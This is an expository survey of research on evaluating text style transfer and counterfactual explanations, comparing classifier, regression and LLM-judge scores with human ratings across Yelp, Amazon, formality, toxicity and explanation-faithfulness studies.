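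The rank correlation between the classifier scores and the human style ratings across the seven systems was 0.991 on Yelp reviews. It was 0.982 on image captions, which the systems had to make romantic or humorous, and −0.036 on Amazon product reviews. The table gives the Amazon figures, where "success" is the share of edits that the worker rated 4 or 5 on all three criteria.

| System | Classifier score | Human rating of target sentiment | Human rating of content | Success |
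|---|---|---|---|---|
| CrossAligned | 74.1% | 2.9 | 2.5 | 7% |
| RetrieveOnly | 70.3% | 3.1 | 2.8 | 17% |
| TemplateBased | 68.7% | 3.1 | 3.6 | 19% |
| MultiDecoder | 68.3% | 2.8 | 2.6 | 7% |
| DeleteAndRetrieve | 48.0% | 3.4 | 3.7 | 29% |
| DeleteOnly | 45.6% | 3.2 | 3.8 | 24% |
| StyleEmbedding | 43.3% | 2.8 | 2.9 | 11% |

CrossAligned, one of the adversarial systems, has the highest classifier score (74.1%) but ties for the lowest success rate (7%). DeleteAndRetrieve has the highest success rate but ranks fifth on classifier score. It deletes the words typical of the old sentiment, takes replacements from a similar review with the target sentiment, and uses a neural network to write the new sentence. Part of the gap between CrossAligned's two scores arises because success also requires keeping the content, which CrossAligned often lost and a sentiment classifier does not measure. The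 ratings of sentiment alone are a fairer comparison, and DeleteAndRetrieve still scores higher on them, with 3.4 to CrossAligned's 2.9.

Li and colleagues traced the failure to the link between products and sentiment in the training data, described in the first section. That link would most hurt systems that keep the product in the sentence. To reverse a complaint about "the worst game", DeleteAndRetrieve produced a sentence about "the best game", while CrossAligned produced one about "the best thing", which removed the product. The table only partly fits this explanation, because TemplateBased kept the content fairly well and still scored 68.7%.

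The Amazon systems were also hard to tell apart. Their average sentiment ratings ran from 2.8 to 3.4, compared with 2.1 to 4.2 on Yelp, and even human-written rewrites averaged only 3.7. With seven systems, a rough 95% interval around the Amazon correlation of −0.036 runs from about −0.8 to 0.75, so the true correlation may be moderately positive but is very unlikely to be as high as on Yelp. Combining the three datasets gives a correlation of 0.810, which obscures the poor result on Amazon. The combined figure is also hard to interpret because Li and colleagues found that workers rated each sentence largely by comparison with the others in the batch, so a 3 on Amazon need not mean the same as a 3 on Yelp.

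The system that the classifier scores highest may not be the best editor, even with the correlation of 0.991. On Yelp, the top score of 95.4% went to RetrieveOnly, which returns someone else's positive review unchanged. People also gave RetrieveOnly the highest sentiment rating, but its success rate was 25%, below DeleteAndRetrieve's 29%.

Pang and Gimpel measured how often annotators agreed with the classifier on individual sentences. For each of two tasks, they took 100 edits from four versions of a transfer system. One task was Yelp sentiment, and the other was a literature task in which the two styles were Dickens and modern fiction. Annotators had to choose one of the two styles for each edit. They agreed with the classifier on 94% of the Yelp edits (95% interval about 88% to 97%) and 84% of the literature edits (about 76% to 90%).

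The same classifiers had correctly labelled 97.4% of genuine Yelp sentences and 93.3% of genuine literary ones, where the correct label is the corpus the sentence came from. Their agreement with human ratings of edited text was lower, especially for literature, though some of the drop may come from annotators who could not recognise Dickens.

Even with 94% agreement, a target-label rate can be off by as much as six percentage points. The classifier found the target sentiment in about 81% of these systems' Yelp edits. In a sample of 100, the annotators would have found 75 successes if all six disagreements were false alarms, and 87 if all six were missed successes. A correction of the kind described in the previous section requires the number of each type of disagreement, which an overall agreement rate doesn't provide.

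Pang and Gimpel also asked people to compare pairs of systems with almost the same classifier score. Annotators called the style a tie in 71% to 89% of comparisons. Frequent ties are consistent with a good classifier, but they don't show whether it can correctly rank systems whose styles differ.

Mir and colleagues tried to improve on the target-label rate with direction-corrected Earth Mover's Distance, the measure of moved probability that the first section worked through for two labels. For K labels in order, each one unit from the next, the distance is

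$$\mathrm{EMD}(x,x') = \sum_{k=1}^{K-1}\bigl|F_k(x)-F_k(x')\bigr|$$

where F_k is the total probability of the first k labels. Suppose a classifier gives a review probabilities of 0.80 for negative, 0.15 for neutral and 0.05 for positive, and an edit changes them to 0.30, 0.50 and 0.20. The running totals differ by 0.50 after the first label and 0.15 after the second, so the distance is 0.65. The score is positive because the edit moved towards the target. The target-label rate would count the same edit as a failure, because the most likely label is neutral.

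Mir and colleagues tested the measure on 244 Yelp edits from each of three systems, with three raters per edit. With one classifier, the average correlation with human ratings across the systems rose from 0.516 ± 0.047 for target-label scoring to 0.543 ± 0.045 for the new measure. With a second classifier, it rose from 0.537 ± 0.046 to 0.558 ± 0.044. Both gains are smaller than the error margins. Switching from the first classifier to the second while keeping target-label scoring also raised the correlation by 0.021, so the choice of classifier mattered about as much as the choice of measure.

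The correlation rose for all three systems with both classifiers. The largest gain was for DeleteAndRetrieve, from 0.470 to 0.539 with the first classifier. Because both measures scored the same edits, a test on the paired differences might detect an improvement that the separate margins do not show. The experiment used only two sentiment labels, so it did not test the case with several labels, where the measure would be most useful.

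### Formality, where most edits are near neutral

Formality is more obviously a matter of degree than the sentiment of a Yelp review. Briakou, Agrawal and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Evaluation Metrics for Style Transfer*, surveyed 23 papers on formality transfer, most of which used a classifier trained to tell formal sentences from informal ones. These classifiers usually labelled 80% to 90% of human-written test sentences correctly. But in 59% of evaluations, the system with the best classifier score was not the one people preferred for style.

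The 59% failure rate is rough, because only about ten of the papers compared classifier scores with human ratings. Picking one of five systems at random would miss the favourite 80% of the time, so the classifiers still have some value. But a failure rate this high makes their accuracy on human-written sentences a poor guide to how well they choose between systems.

Briakou and colleagues then tested the evaluators on the output of five systems in each of four languages: English, Brazilian Portuguese, French and Italian. Their best classifier had an F1 score of 90 out of 100 on human-written English. F1 combines the share of "formal" labels that are correct with the share of formal sentences that the classifier finds. People had rated the systems' outputs from −3 (very informal) to +3 (very formal). The classifier did well near the ends of this scale but badly near the middle, where most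 of the outputs were. In the languages other than English, it also labeled too many outputs "formal".

The classifier was trained on informal sentences and people's formal rewrites of them, and its accuracy is usually tested on more sentences of the same kind. Such tests seldom include texts like the lukewarm-soup review, which a system produces when it only partly changes the formality. Briakou and colleagues therefore consider tests on human rewrites potentially misleading. They recommend a regression model trained on sentences that people have rated for formality on a seven-point scale. The model's scores had rank correlations with the human ratings of 0.67 in English, 0.72 in Portuguese, 0.59 in French and 0.61 in Italian.

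The argument for regression is convincing in principle, because a yes-or-no label discards the difference between slightly and very formal, but the direct evidence is weaker. Briakou and colleagues report F1 for the classifiers and rank correlations for the regression models, so the two cannot be compared at the sentence level. At the system level, the regression model ordered 35 of 40 system pairs the same way as the human formality ratings, and the classifier ordered 33. With five systems per language, a difference of two pairs is too small to show which is better.

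Reference BLEU, an older measure that compares an output with a human-written rewrite, best matched people's rankings of the systems on overall quality. It got 30 of the 40 pairs right. Among the recommended measures, formality regression got 25; chrF, which compares sequences of characters in the output and the source, got 22; and a fluency score from a language model got 19. Guessing would get about 20.

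This is probably because each recommended measure covers a single property, while the annotators considered formality, meaning and fluency together. For example, an exact copy of the source gets a perfect chrF score but is no more formal. It is hard for a text to overlap heavily with a good formal rewrite without doing reasonably well on all three properties. Formality regression and chrF did much better on the properties they are meant to measure, with 35 and 36 pairs.

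Reference BLEU also agreed with human ratings of meaning better at the system level than on individual sentences. Its sentence-level correlation with those ratings was 0.31 in English, 0.12 in French, 0.05 in Portuguese and 0.00 in Italian, but it correctly ordered seven to ten of the ten system pairs in each language. A single reference is a poor measure of one sentence because a good rewrite can use different words, but much of that noise averages out over a test set. Briakou and colleagues advise against using reference BLEU to score meaning, and call their system-level results suggestive because they had few systems to compare.

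Lai and colleagues added an LLM judge in 2023 and tested formality transfer in both directions. For each direction, they used 40 source sentences with nine versions of each, eight from systems and one by a person. Each version had six human judgments. ChatGPT received a source sentence with all its versions and scored each version from 0 to 100. The sentence-level figures below are Kendall correlations, which compare the number of pairs of edits that are in the same order in two sets of scores with the number that are in opposite orders.

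| Scorer of style | More formal: system pairs correct | More formal: sentences | Less formal: system pairs correct | Less formal: sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators compared with each other | 88.9% | 0.44 | 72.2% | 0.02 |
| Classifier, trained on formal rewrites | 91.7% | 0.59 | 41.7% | 0.04 |
| Classifier, trained on rated sentences | 86.1% | 0.29 | 58.3% | 0.10 |
| Regression, trained on rated sentences | 91.7% | 0.48 | 47.2% | −0.11 |
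| ChatGPT | 86.1% | 0.47 | 66.7% | 0.17 |

For edits that made a sentence more formal, every scorer ordered the systems well. For edits that made a sentence less formal, the annotators hardly agreed with each other about individual sentences, and the two scorers that had done best at ordering systems fell slightly below chance. ChatGPT did best here, but a correlation of 0.17 with ratings this inconsistent is little evidence of its quality, because unreliable ratings limit the correlation that even a perfect evaluator can reach (see the first section). Averaging the two directions would hide this difference, since the classifier trained on formal rewrites would appear to get a mediocre 67% of pairs right.

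The table also allows a comparison that Briakou and colleagues did not make, between a classifier and a regression model trained on the same rated sentences. On edits towards formality, the sentence-level correlation was 0.29 for the classifier and 0.48 for the regression model. The classifier trained on formal rewrites reached 0.59, so suitable training data helped more than a graded output did.

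ChatGPT's scores were not fully consistent. When two systems produced the same sentence, "That way you can still go by your last name", ChatGPT gave one copy 90 for preserved content and the other 100. In another case, it returned an apology about offensive language instead of scores. Both problems matter most for individual sentences, because their scores are not averaged.

### GPT-4 and Llama on sentiment and toxicity

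In 2025, Mukherjee and colleagues carried out the main recent comparison for sentiment. Their edits came from GPT-3.5, Llama 2, Mistral 7B and older fine-tuned models. The task was either to reverse a sentence's sentiment, in English, Hindi or Bengali, or to remove its toxicity, in English or Hindi. The table shows Pearson correlations between each evaluator's style scores and the human ratings. A Pearson correlation is 1 when the scores, plotted against the ratings, lie exactly on a rising straight line.

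| Evaluator | Sentiment, English | Sentiment, Hindi | Sentiment, Bengali | Toxicity, English | Toxicity, Hindi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier, label | 0.51 | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.36 | 0.38 |
| Classifier, probability | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.39 | 0.41 |
| GPT-4, graded | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| GPT-4, yes or no | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.77 | 0.61 | 0.60 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, graded | 0.16 | −0.11 | −0.17 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
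| Llama 3.1 8B, yes or no | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.24 | 0.27 |

On English sentiment, GPT-4 reached 0.92, the fine-tuned classifier 0.51 and Llama 0.16. Squared, these values are 0.85, 0.26 and 0.03. By Arawjo's thresholds of 0.4 and 0.2 for the squared values, GPT-4 passes comfortably, the classifier is doubtful and Llama fails. On English toxicity, GPT-4 still passes with a squared value of 0.55, but the classifier fails with 0.13.

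The two LLMs' results differ so much that a general claim about the validity of LLM judges would be too broad. The models differ in size, training and developer, so comparing them doesn't show what caused the gap. Research on counterfactual edits has compared more judges.

Llama's results depend heavily on the answer format. When Mukherjee and colleagues asked it for a yes-or-no verdict instead of a rating, its correlation on English sentiment rose from 0.16 to 0.49, almost as high as the classifier's. On Hindi sentiment, it rose from slightly below zero to 0.50. Llama could evidently tell positive from negative fairly often, but this ability did not show in its ratings. GPT-4's correlation fell little with the yes-or-no format on sentiment but more on toxicity, where it dropped from 0.74 to 0.61 in English. A graded score is therefore useful only from an evaluator that can use the scale,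 and testing both formats on the same human-labelled sample is an easy way to check this.

Replacing the fine-tuned classifier's label with its probability made almost no difference. The correlation stayed at 0.51 on English sentiment and rose by 0.02 to 0.05 elsewhere. This agrees with the small gains Mir and colleagues found six years earlier. A probability from a classifier trained on two labels measures confidence in a label, which may not match how positive the text is.

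Mukherjee and colleagues also tested a statistical score that measures the difference between the style distributions of the source and the edit. On English sentiment, its Pearson correlation with human ratings was 0.67, higher than the classifier's. But its Spearman correlation, which uses only the order of the scores, was 0.40, lower than the classifier's 0.49. The two statistics can rank evaluators differently because a few extreme edits can raise or lower a Pearson correlation. GPT-4 had the highest correlation on both measures, with a Spearman correlation of 0.81.

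Several combined scores in the paper also did well, but their weights came from the same human ratings used to test them, so Mukherjee and colleagues call them oracle metrics. They indicate what a combination might achieve, but a researcher with new data could not expect the same figures.

### Content and fluency

GPT-4's lead did not extend to content preservation. On English sentiment, its Pearson correlation with human content ratings was 0.42, below the 0.54 for cosine similarity between sentence vectors. The order again depends on the statistic, since GPT-4 had the higher Spearman correlation, 0.36 against 0.27. BLEU correlated weakly by either measure, at 0.24 and 0.22. On Hindi toxicity, GPT-4's Pearson correlation was 0.46, while two neural similarity scores, BERTScore and BLEURT, both reached 0.62.

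Content is harder to score partly because people disagree about whether changing sentiment words counts as losing content. When Mir and colleagues masked those words for human raters too, agreement rose from 0.173 to 0.297 on Fleiss' kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, but the ratings were still noisy.

Studies seem to disagree on how closely perplexity tracks human ratings of fluency. Pang and Gimpel reported strong rank correlations, 0.81 on Yelp and 0.67 on literature, but Mir and colleagues found no significant correlation. In the data from Mukherjee and colleagues, the Pearson correlation for GPT-2's perplexity was 0.13 on English sentiment and 0.06 on English toxicity. GPT-4's ratings correlated better on sentiment, at 0.43, but reached only 0.16 on toxicity.

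Part of the explanation may be how much the edits differed in fluency. Pang and Gimpel's systems could produce anything from a clean sentence to a broken string of words, and most evaluators can tell those apart. Large language models rarely write broken sentences, so the differences left to detect are small. A narrower spread of true scores lowers a correlation even if the evaluator's errors stay the same size, just as it lowered the reliability coefficient in the previous section. It is therefore also risky to compare correlations for sentiment with those for toxicity, or those for English with those for Bengali, unless the ratings vary by similar amounts.

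When Mukherjee and colleagues asked GPT-4 for a single overall score, its correlation with overall human judgments was 0.73 on English sentiment and 0.65 on English toxicity. For the geometric mean of the best older measures of style, content and fluency, the correlations were only 0.32 and −0.04. GPT-4's score is therefore a much better summary, but it combines the three properties, so a researcher cannot tell from a low score whether an edit failed on sentiment or changed the subject.

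### Alternatives to correlation and the evidence from 2026

Jangra and de Wynter (2026), in *Fantastic Metrics and How to Find Them*, reject correlation as the main test of an evaluator, partly because it varies between datasets and languages. They fit a regression that predicts human ratings from an evaluator's scores, then compare its predictions with two reference points. The first is always predicting the average rating, which needs no evaluator, and the second is how well people agree with each other. An evaluator that barely beats the average is of little use, even if its correlation with human ratings is significant. If it comes close to human agreement, it has little room to improve.

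The regression also removes differences of scale. Scores from a judge that uses only 70 to 100 and from a similarity measure that runs from 0 to 1 both become predictions on the human rating scale. Jangra and de Wynter applied the method to 32 evaluators in 10 languages, on four properties of text written in a particular person's style. After this calibration, even simple measures based on shared strings or sentence vectors could match strong LLM judges.

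Their task was imitating a person's style, so the finding may not apply to reversing the sentiment of a review, where string overlap with the source is a poor indicator of success. Calibration also requires human ratings from the setting being evaluated. A simple measure fitted to such ratings has an advantage over a judge given only a prompt, so a fair comparison gives both access to the same ratings, as Jangra and de Wynter did.

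Direct replications of the GPT-4 result with newer judges are hard to find. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) reviews 33 papers on multilingual LLM judges and lists only the one by Mukherjee and colleagues under style transfer. *Evaluating Text Style Transfer* (2025) covers more languages but not sentiment. It compares word-overlap measures, neural scores and LLM judges with human annotations for detoxification in nine languages, and tests whether fine-tuning a model for the task brings its scores closer to people's.

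The correlation of 0.92 therefore applies to GPT-4 with a particular prompt, judging English sentences edited by models from 2023 and earlier. A newer judge may well do better, but newer editors make subtler changes and fewer obvious mistakes, which can lower the correlation even for a better judge. Using a current model to compare current editors requires new human ratings of each editor's output, including enough partly successful edits to test the judge where it is most likely to make mistakes.

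## Comparisons of different judges on the same counterfactual edits

Human ratings are not always the right standard for counterfactual edits, because an edit can serve as an explanation or as training data. If the edited lukewarm-soup review flips a sentiment classifier's label to positive, it helps explain that classifier even if every human reader still sees a complaint. To serve as training data, the edited review needs a correct label from people or from a judge independent of the model that wrote it.

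### Asking the explained model

Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024), in *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?*, used what they call a self-consistency check to test whether chatbots can explain their own decisions with counterfactual edits. They ask a model to label a film review, then to edit it with as few changes as possible so that the sentiment becomes the opposite. The same model then labels the edited review in a new session, because in the old one it could simply repeat the label from the request. If it gives the requested label, the explanation counts as faithful, meaning that it matches the model's behaviour.

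Madsen and colleagues kept only the reviews that the model had initially labelled correctly. If the model had labelled a positive review as negative, a request to make the review negative could succeed without any change to the text.

The researchers ran the check on five models from 2023. Llama 2 and Mistral passed it consistently only on film reviews, and did worse on multiple-choice questions and on judging whether one text follows from another. Falcon did poorly on all the tasks. The researchers also tested two kinds of explanation that remove words. In the first, the model lists the words it needs for its decision and the researchers black them out, after which the model should answer "unknown". In the second, the model blacks out the words itself. On film reviews, Llama 2 did best with counterfactual edits, Mistral with word lists and Falcon 40B with its own blacked-out text. A good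 result therefore applies only to the model, task and kind of explanation tested.

In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) repeated the check on ten models from the Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families. The smallest Llama model changed its own label on 3% of film reviews and the largest on 82%. For Qwen2.5, the rate rose from 17% to 94%. Across film reviews and a second task, the rate rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling in model size.

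Kalyvas and colleagues also asked each model to name the words behind its decision and then change only those. This usually moved the edits closer to the passages people had marked as reasons for the label. With Qwen2.5-72B on film reviews, the share of changes inside those passages rose from 54% to 60%, but the flip rate fell from 94% to 83%. A judge who rated edits by how sensible they looked to people could have preferred the ones from this prompt, even though they explained the model's decisions less well.

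### Flips that come from changing too much

A model can pass the self-consistency check by rewriting nearly all of the text. In one example from Madsen and colleagues, Llama 2 70B was asked to make a short, angry review of a film about the Australian outlaw Ned Kelly positive with as few edits as possible. It replaced almost the whole review with longer praise, then labelled the new version positive. The explanation passed the check, but it doesn't show which words made the original negative.

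For free text, nobody can list every possible edit to find the smallest one that works. Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, avoided this problem by using small tables in place of reviews. In one task, a model predicts from a person's age and education whether they earn more than $50,000 a year. There are only 1,920 combinations, so the researchers could ask for a prediction on each of them and find the nearest one with the opposite answer. If x is the original, x′ the model's edit and x\* the nearest input that changes the prediction, the excess distance is

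$$d(x,x')-d(x,x^{*})$$

where d runs from 0 to 1 across the whole dataset.

Edits by OpenAI's o3 changed its own prediction every time on all three datasets, but their excess distance was 0.16 for income, 0.42 for house prices and 0.50 for heart disease. When o3 had to turn a cheap house into one worth over $1.5 million, it chose the largest possible house in 46% of cases, which is accurate about its predictions but almost useless as an explanation.

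When seven models were asked for the smallest possible change, their average flip rate on the income data fell from 97.14% to 36.30%, because most edits were too small to change the prediction. *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?* likewise found that models' predictions often disagreed with their own counterfactual reasoning. Reports of flip rates for explanations should therefore include a measure of edit size.

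### Fifteen judges and ninety readers

When counterfactual edits are used as training data, the explained model's prediction no longer determines whether an edit succeeded, so a researcher has to choose a judge. *Truth or Twist?*, by Wang and colleagues, compares 15 judges on edits from five generators (three Qwen2.5 models and two Llama 3 models). The generators used two prompting methods. FIZLE prompts a model to find the key words in a text and use them to guide the edit. FLARE prompts it to identify the text's underlying features, then find the words linked to those features, and then make minimal changes to those words.

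The texts came from three datasets: AG News, with four news topics; SST2, with positive and negative film reviews; and SNLI, a natural language inference dataset. Each SNLI label marks whether a premise implies a hypothesis, contradicts it, or does neither.

Wang and colleagues grouped the judges by their relationship to the generator:

- **Same model:** the generator judges its own edits, which risks self-preference, a tendency to overrate its own output.
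- **Same family:** for example, Qwen2.5-72B judges edits by Qwen2.5-7B.
- **Distilled:** the judge has the generator's size and architecture, but DeepSeek trained it further on text from its stronger R1 model.
- **Independent, fine-tuned:** a BERT or RoBERTa classifier, trained on the dataset that the original texts came from.
- **Independent, not fine-tuned:** Phi-4 or Mistral-Large, which receives only a prompt.

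To provide the human standard, 90 native English speakers each labelled 15 edited texts. The sample had 45 edits for each generator and dataset. The paper reports separate human flip rates for the two prompting methods, 30 rates in all. Agreement between readers was moderate, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.55.

The gaps in the published table are the human flip rate minus each judge's flip rate, although the paper's text defines them the other way around. On SNLI, people found flips in 100% of the edits and Phi-4 has a gap of +13.80 for one generator, so the text's definition would put Phi-4's rate at an impossible 113.8%. The raw rates in the paper's appendix also confirm that the human rate comes first.

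The table below converts the gaps into flip rates for one generator, Qwen2.5-14B with FIZLE. The last column shows the mean absolute published gap over all 30 combinations of generator, dataset and method.

| Judge | News topics | Film reviews | Inference | Average gap, all combinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 84% | 58% | 100% | |
| Phi-4 (independent) | 70% | 85% | 86% | about 26 points |
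| Same family | 67% | 86% | 79% | about 27 points |
| Same model | 63% | 86% | 82% | about 28 points |
| Distilled | 64% | 87% | 82% | about 29 points |
| Mistral-Large (independent) | 57% | 86% | 78% | about 31 points |
| BERT (fine-tuned) | 38% | 81% | 68% | about 32 points |
| RoBERTa (fine-tuned) | 41% | 82% | 61% | about 34 points |

With the sign corrected, the judges reported too many flips in at least 64 of the 70 comparisons on film reviews, but too few in all 70 on inference and in 65 of 70 on news. On sentiment, then, they accept many edits that people reject, whereas the stated sign would wrongly imply that they are too strict.

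Wang and colleagues ranked the relationships by dividing the number of times each kind of judge came closest to the human rate by the number of times it came furthest from it. Independent judges without fine-tuning had the best ratio, 2.17, compared with 0.83 for distilled judges and 0.54 for fine-tuned ones.

The poor result for fine-tuned classifiers is striking because they were generally the most accurate on the original, unedited texts. On AG News, BERT had an F1 score of 95 and Phi-4 had 80. Yet when Llama 3 8B edited news stories with FLARE, people found a new topic in 87% of them and BERT in only 18%. (On film reviews and inference, the best Qwen2.5 models were about as accurate as the fine-tuned classifiers.)

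Wang and colleagues suggest that training on the target dataset contaminates the judge. A related explanation is that a classifier trained on ordinary news has had no half-changed stories in its training data. In one of their examples, Llama 3 70B rewrote a baseball report as business news by writing that the pitcher Randy Johnson "struck out 14 deals". The player and team names remained, so a classifier that associates such names with sport could easily keep the old label.

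### How much the ranking can bear

The ratio of closest to furthest finishes is a crude statistic. Thirteen closest and 6 furthest finishes would give a ratio of 2.17, and changing one closest finish to a furthest one would lower it to 1.71. The ratio also does not reflect the size of the differences. For the generator in the table, the best and worst judges were only 6 points apart on film reviews but 31 points apart on news, yet each dataset contributes one closest and one furthest finish.

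Fine-tuned classifiers still come last when judges are compared by average gap, but the independent LLMs, Phi-4 and Mistral-Large, together average about 29 points, no better than the generators judging their own edits. The result is good evidence against using a classifier fine-tuned on the same dataset, but weak evidence that an independent LLM is a better judge than the generator. Using an independent judge is still a sensible precaution against errors that the judge and generator might share.

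Even the best judges differed from the human rate by 22.78 percentage points on average. Choosing the closest judge for each of the 30 combinations gives a similar gap of about 22 points, but a researcher could make that choice only after collecting the human labels. When a single judge was used for all combinations, Phi-4 did best, with a gap of about 26 points.

Some of this gap comes from the human labels. With 45 texts, a human rate of 58% has a 95% margin of error of about 14 points. The judges' rates in the main table come from the full set of edits, which may differ from the sample. When there are only two labels, reader errors also pull the measured flip rate towards 50%. If the kappa of 0.55 applied to film reviews and readers made independent mistakes, each reader would mislabel about 13% of texts, and a true flip rate of 85% would be measured as 76%. That would account for about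 a third of the gap between Phi-4 and people on film reviews in the table.

The inference results are harder to interpret. People found a flip in every sampled edit from every generator, with both methods. A judge that always answered "flipped" would match them perfectly, so the ranking on this dataset measures how readily a judge reports a flip. Wang and colleagues suspect that readers relied heavily on inserted keywords. The instructions may also have made the question unclear. They described the study as being about how people simulate a model's behaviour, which concerns explanations, but the task was to choose the most appropriate label, which concerns training data.

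The reported labeling figures are also inconsistent. Ninety people labeling 15 texts each would produce 1,350 labels, but 30 samples of 45 texts each, with at least two readers per text, would require at least 2,700.

Finally, the comparison uses overall rates, and two raters can have the same rate while disagreeing about individual texts. If people and a judge each find 28 flips among 45 edits, they may have as few as 11 in common. On FLARE edits of film reviews, Mistral-Large's rate was the closest to people's for four of the five generators, although it was the second least accurate of the 15 judges on unedited film reviews. On inference, its rate was the furthest from people's for all five generators. Mistral-Large reported fewer flips than most judges, so its rate was closer to people's when the other judges reported too many flips, but further away when they reported too few. Publishing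 the agreement on each text, with separate true-positive and false-positive rates, would show whether a judge had found the same flips as people.

### Whether better judges make better training data

Wang and colleagues also tested the judges' labels as training data. They trained a BERT model on 500 original texts plus an edited version of each, labelled by one of the judges, and compared it with a model trained on the 500 originals alone. On the AG News test set, accuracy rose from 0.766 to an average of 0.866 with RoBERTa's labels and 0.847 with Phi-4's. RoBERTa had the largest average gap from people's flip rate, so a close match to that rate doesn't explain why its labels were useful here. The test set follows the same labelling conventions that RoBERTa had learned, which probably helped. Part of the gain may also come from training on twice as many texts.

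On edited texts with human labels, the extra training data raised accuracy for film reviews in every case, from 0.516 to between 0.523 and 0.600. For news, it lowered accuracy in all 35 combinations of generator and judge, from 0.307 to between 0.235 and 0.301. The correlation between how closely a judge agreed with people and the accuracy of the resulting model was 0.41 on news and weak on the other datasets. These results only loosely support Wang and colleagues' conclusion that closer agreement with people is associated with better training data. Their recommendation to keep people involved in labelling has much better support.

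### A sentiment scorer inside the explained system

The choice between the explained model and an independent judge is less clear when the behaviour to be explained is a classifier's output. In *Prompt-Counterfactual Explanations for Generative AI System Behavior*, Goethals, Provost and Sedoc (2026) look for the part of a prompt that makes a language model write, for example, negative stories. They treat the language model and a sentiment scorer as one system, with the prompt as its input and the score as its output.

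Because a language model can write a different story each time, they run the same prompt m times and average the scores:

$$s(S)=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}C\bigl(G_k(S)\bigr)$$

The algorithm runs a prompt several times and averages the negativity scores of the generated texts. If the average is above a threshold, it masks one word or sentence of the prompt at a time and runs the prompt again. An explanation is a set of words or sentences whose removal brings the average below the threshold, when removing only some of them would not. For "Create a horrible short story about a dog", the explanation was the word "horrible". Without it, GPT-2's stories were positive on average, though many were still negative.

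Goethals and colleagues assume that a good enough classifier exists, and describe their explanations as correct. Up to the randomness of the runs, the explanations are correct about why the system gave a high negativity score, because the scorer is part of the system being explained and cannot be wrong. They are correct about why the stories are negative only if the scorer is accurate both with and without the masked part of the prompt. In that case the scorer is used in place of a reader, so its errors become errors in the explanation.

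Suppose 40% of the stories are negative whether or not the prompt contains a sentence about a funeral. The scorer correctly flags 90% of the negative stories. It also wrongly flags 10% of the others when the prompt lacks the funeral sentence, and 30% when the prompt includes it, because those stories contain words like "grave". The reported rate is therefore 0.36 + 0.18 = 54% with the sentence and 0.36 + 0.06 = 42% without it. With a threshold of 50%, the algorithm returns the funeral sentence as the cause of a change, although the true rate is 40% in both cases. This is another example of differential error, because the scorer's false positive rate differs between the two versions of the prompt.

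Scorer errors can also hide a real cause. If masking a sentence reduces the true share of negative stories from 60% to 45%, a scorer with a true-positive rate of 0.90 and a false-positive rate of 0.20 measures a drop from 62% to 51.5%. Because 51.5% is still above the threshold, the algorithm rejects the correct explanation.

The funeral example is invented, but the scorer in the sentiment study makes such errors likely. Goethals and colleagues used the SentimentIntensityAnalyzer from the NLTK library, which adds up fixed values for individual words and adjusts them with rules for things like negation, so it is not a learned evaluator. One of their prompts is a mock argument about the right to own a dog. Masking two sentences that call interference "immoral" reduced one model's negativity score from 0.99 to 0.00. A word-based scorer tends to treat "immoral" as negative even in a cheerful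 defence of dog owners, so the two sentences may explain the model's word choice better than the sentiment of its output.

Random variation also produces false explanations. In their study of political leaning, Goethals and colleagues ran each prompt ten times and counted masking a word as an explanation if fewer than five outputs were classed as right-leaning. If the true rate of right-leaning outputs is 60% and masking a word has no effect, there is still a 17% chance that it will be counted as an explanation. A headline with ten such words would yield one or two false explanations on average.

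To check the sentiment explanations, Goethals and colleagues paraphrased the sentences that the algorithm had picked out. Average negativity fell from 0.39 to 0.28, compared with 0.31 when they paraphrased randomly chosen sentences. Most of the improvement came from paraphrasing in general, perhaps because the chatbot that wrote the paraphrases tends to sound positive. About a third of the randomly chosen sentences also appeared in an explanation, which would shrink the difference. The same scorer measured the result, so the test cannot detect the scorer's errors. To find them, people would have to label a sample of the stories written with and without the masked sentences. The researchers could then correct each group's rate using the scorer's errors on that group.

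## Testing explanations by what another model can predict from them

A counterfactual edit is a changed version of the input, so researchers can test it by running the explained model on it, but an explanation in words needs a different test. Suppose a system labels a restaurant review negative and explains that "the soup was cold and the waiter ignored the guests". Running the system again won't show whether those were its reasons. Researchers instead give the explanation to an observer, either a person or a second model, who tries to predict the system's decision. Simulatability is how much the explanation helps the observer predict that decision.

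### Checking that the explanation agrees with the decision

One simple test is whether a classifier that reads the explanation predicts the same label. Liu, Yin and Wang (2018), in *Towards Explainable NLP*, built this test into a system for rating electronic products. Their data came from the website PCMag, where each long review has an overall rating and three short comments: one on the product's strengths, one on its weaknesses and one neutral. The system reads the long review, predicts the rating and writes its own three comments as an explanation. A second classifier, trained beforehand on the reviewers' comments, predicts the rating from comments alone.

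This second classifier predicted the exact rating for 46.7% of products from the reviewers' comments, compared with 42.6% for a basic system that used the long reviews. Always answering 4.0, the most common rating, would be right about 35% of the time. The classifier is therefore weak at predicting ratings from explanations.

Liu and colleagues combine the predictions in an "explanation factor":

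$$EF = |p_{\text{generated}}-p_{\text{human}}| + |p_{\text{generated}}-p_{\text{base}}|$$

All three terms are probabilities of the correct rating. The first two come from the second classifier, which bases them on the generated comments and the reviewer's comments, respectively. The third comes from the system's own prediction. Lower scores are better.

Suppose the system gives a negative restaurant review a probability of 0.90 of being negative, and the second classifier gives 0.80 after reading a human explanation. If the second classifier gives 0.75 after reading "cold soup and a rude waiter", the factor is 0.05 + 0.15 = 0.20. The explanation "this is a bad restaurant" only repeats the verdict, but it gets a better score if the classifier gives 0.85 after reading it, because the factor is then 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.10, the lowest possible value in this case.

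Liu and colleagues multiplied the system's training loss by this factor, so the system learned to write comments that the second classifier would classify correctly. The second classifier therefore can't serve as an independent test of those comments. The researchers also asked crowdworkers to compare explanations from systems trained with and without the factor, using 100 products and five judges per product. The judges preferred the explanations from the system trained with the factor in 51.4% of comparisons and those from the basic system in 42.4%. Both systems had rated all of these products correctly, so the comparison provides no evidence about explanations of wrong decisions.

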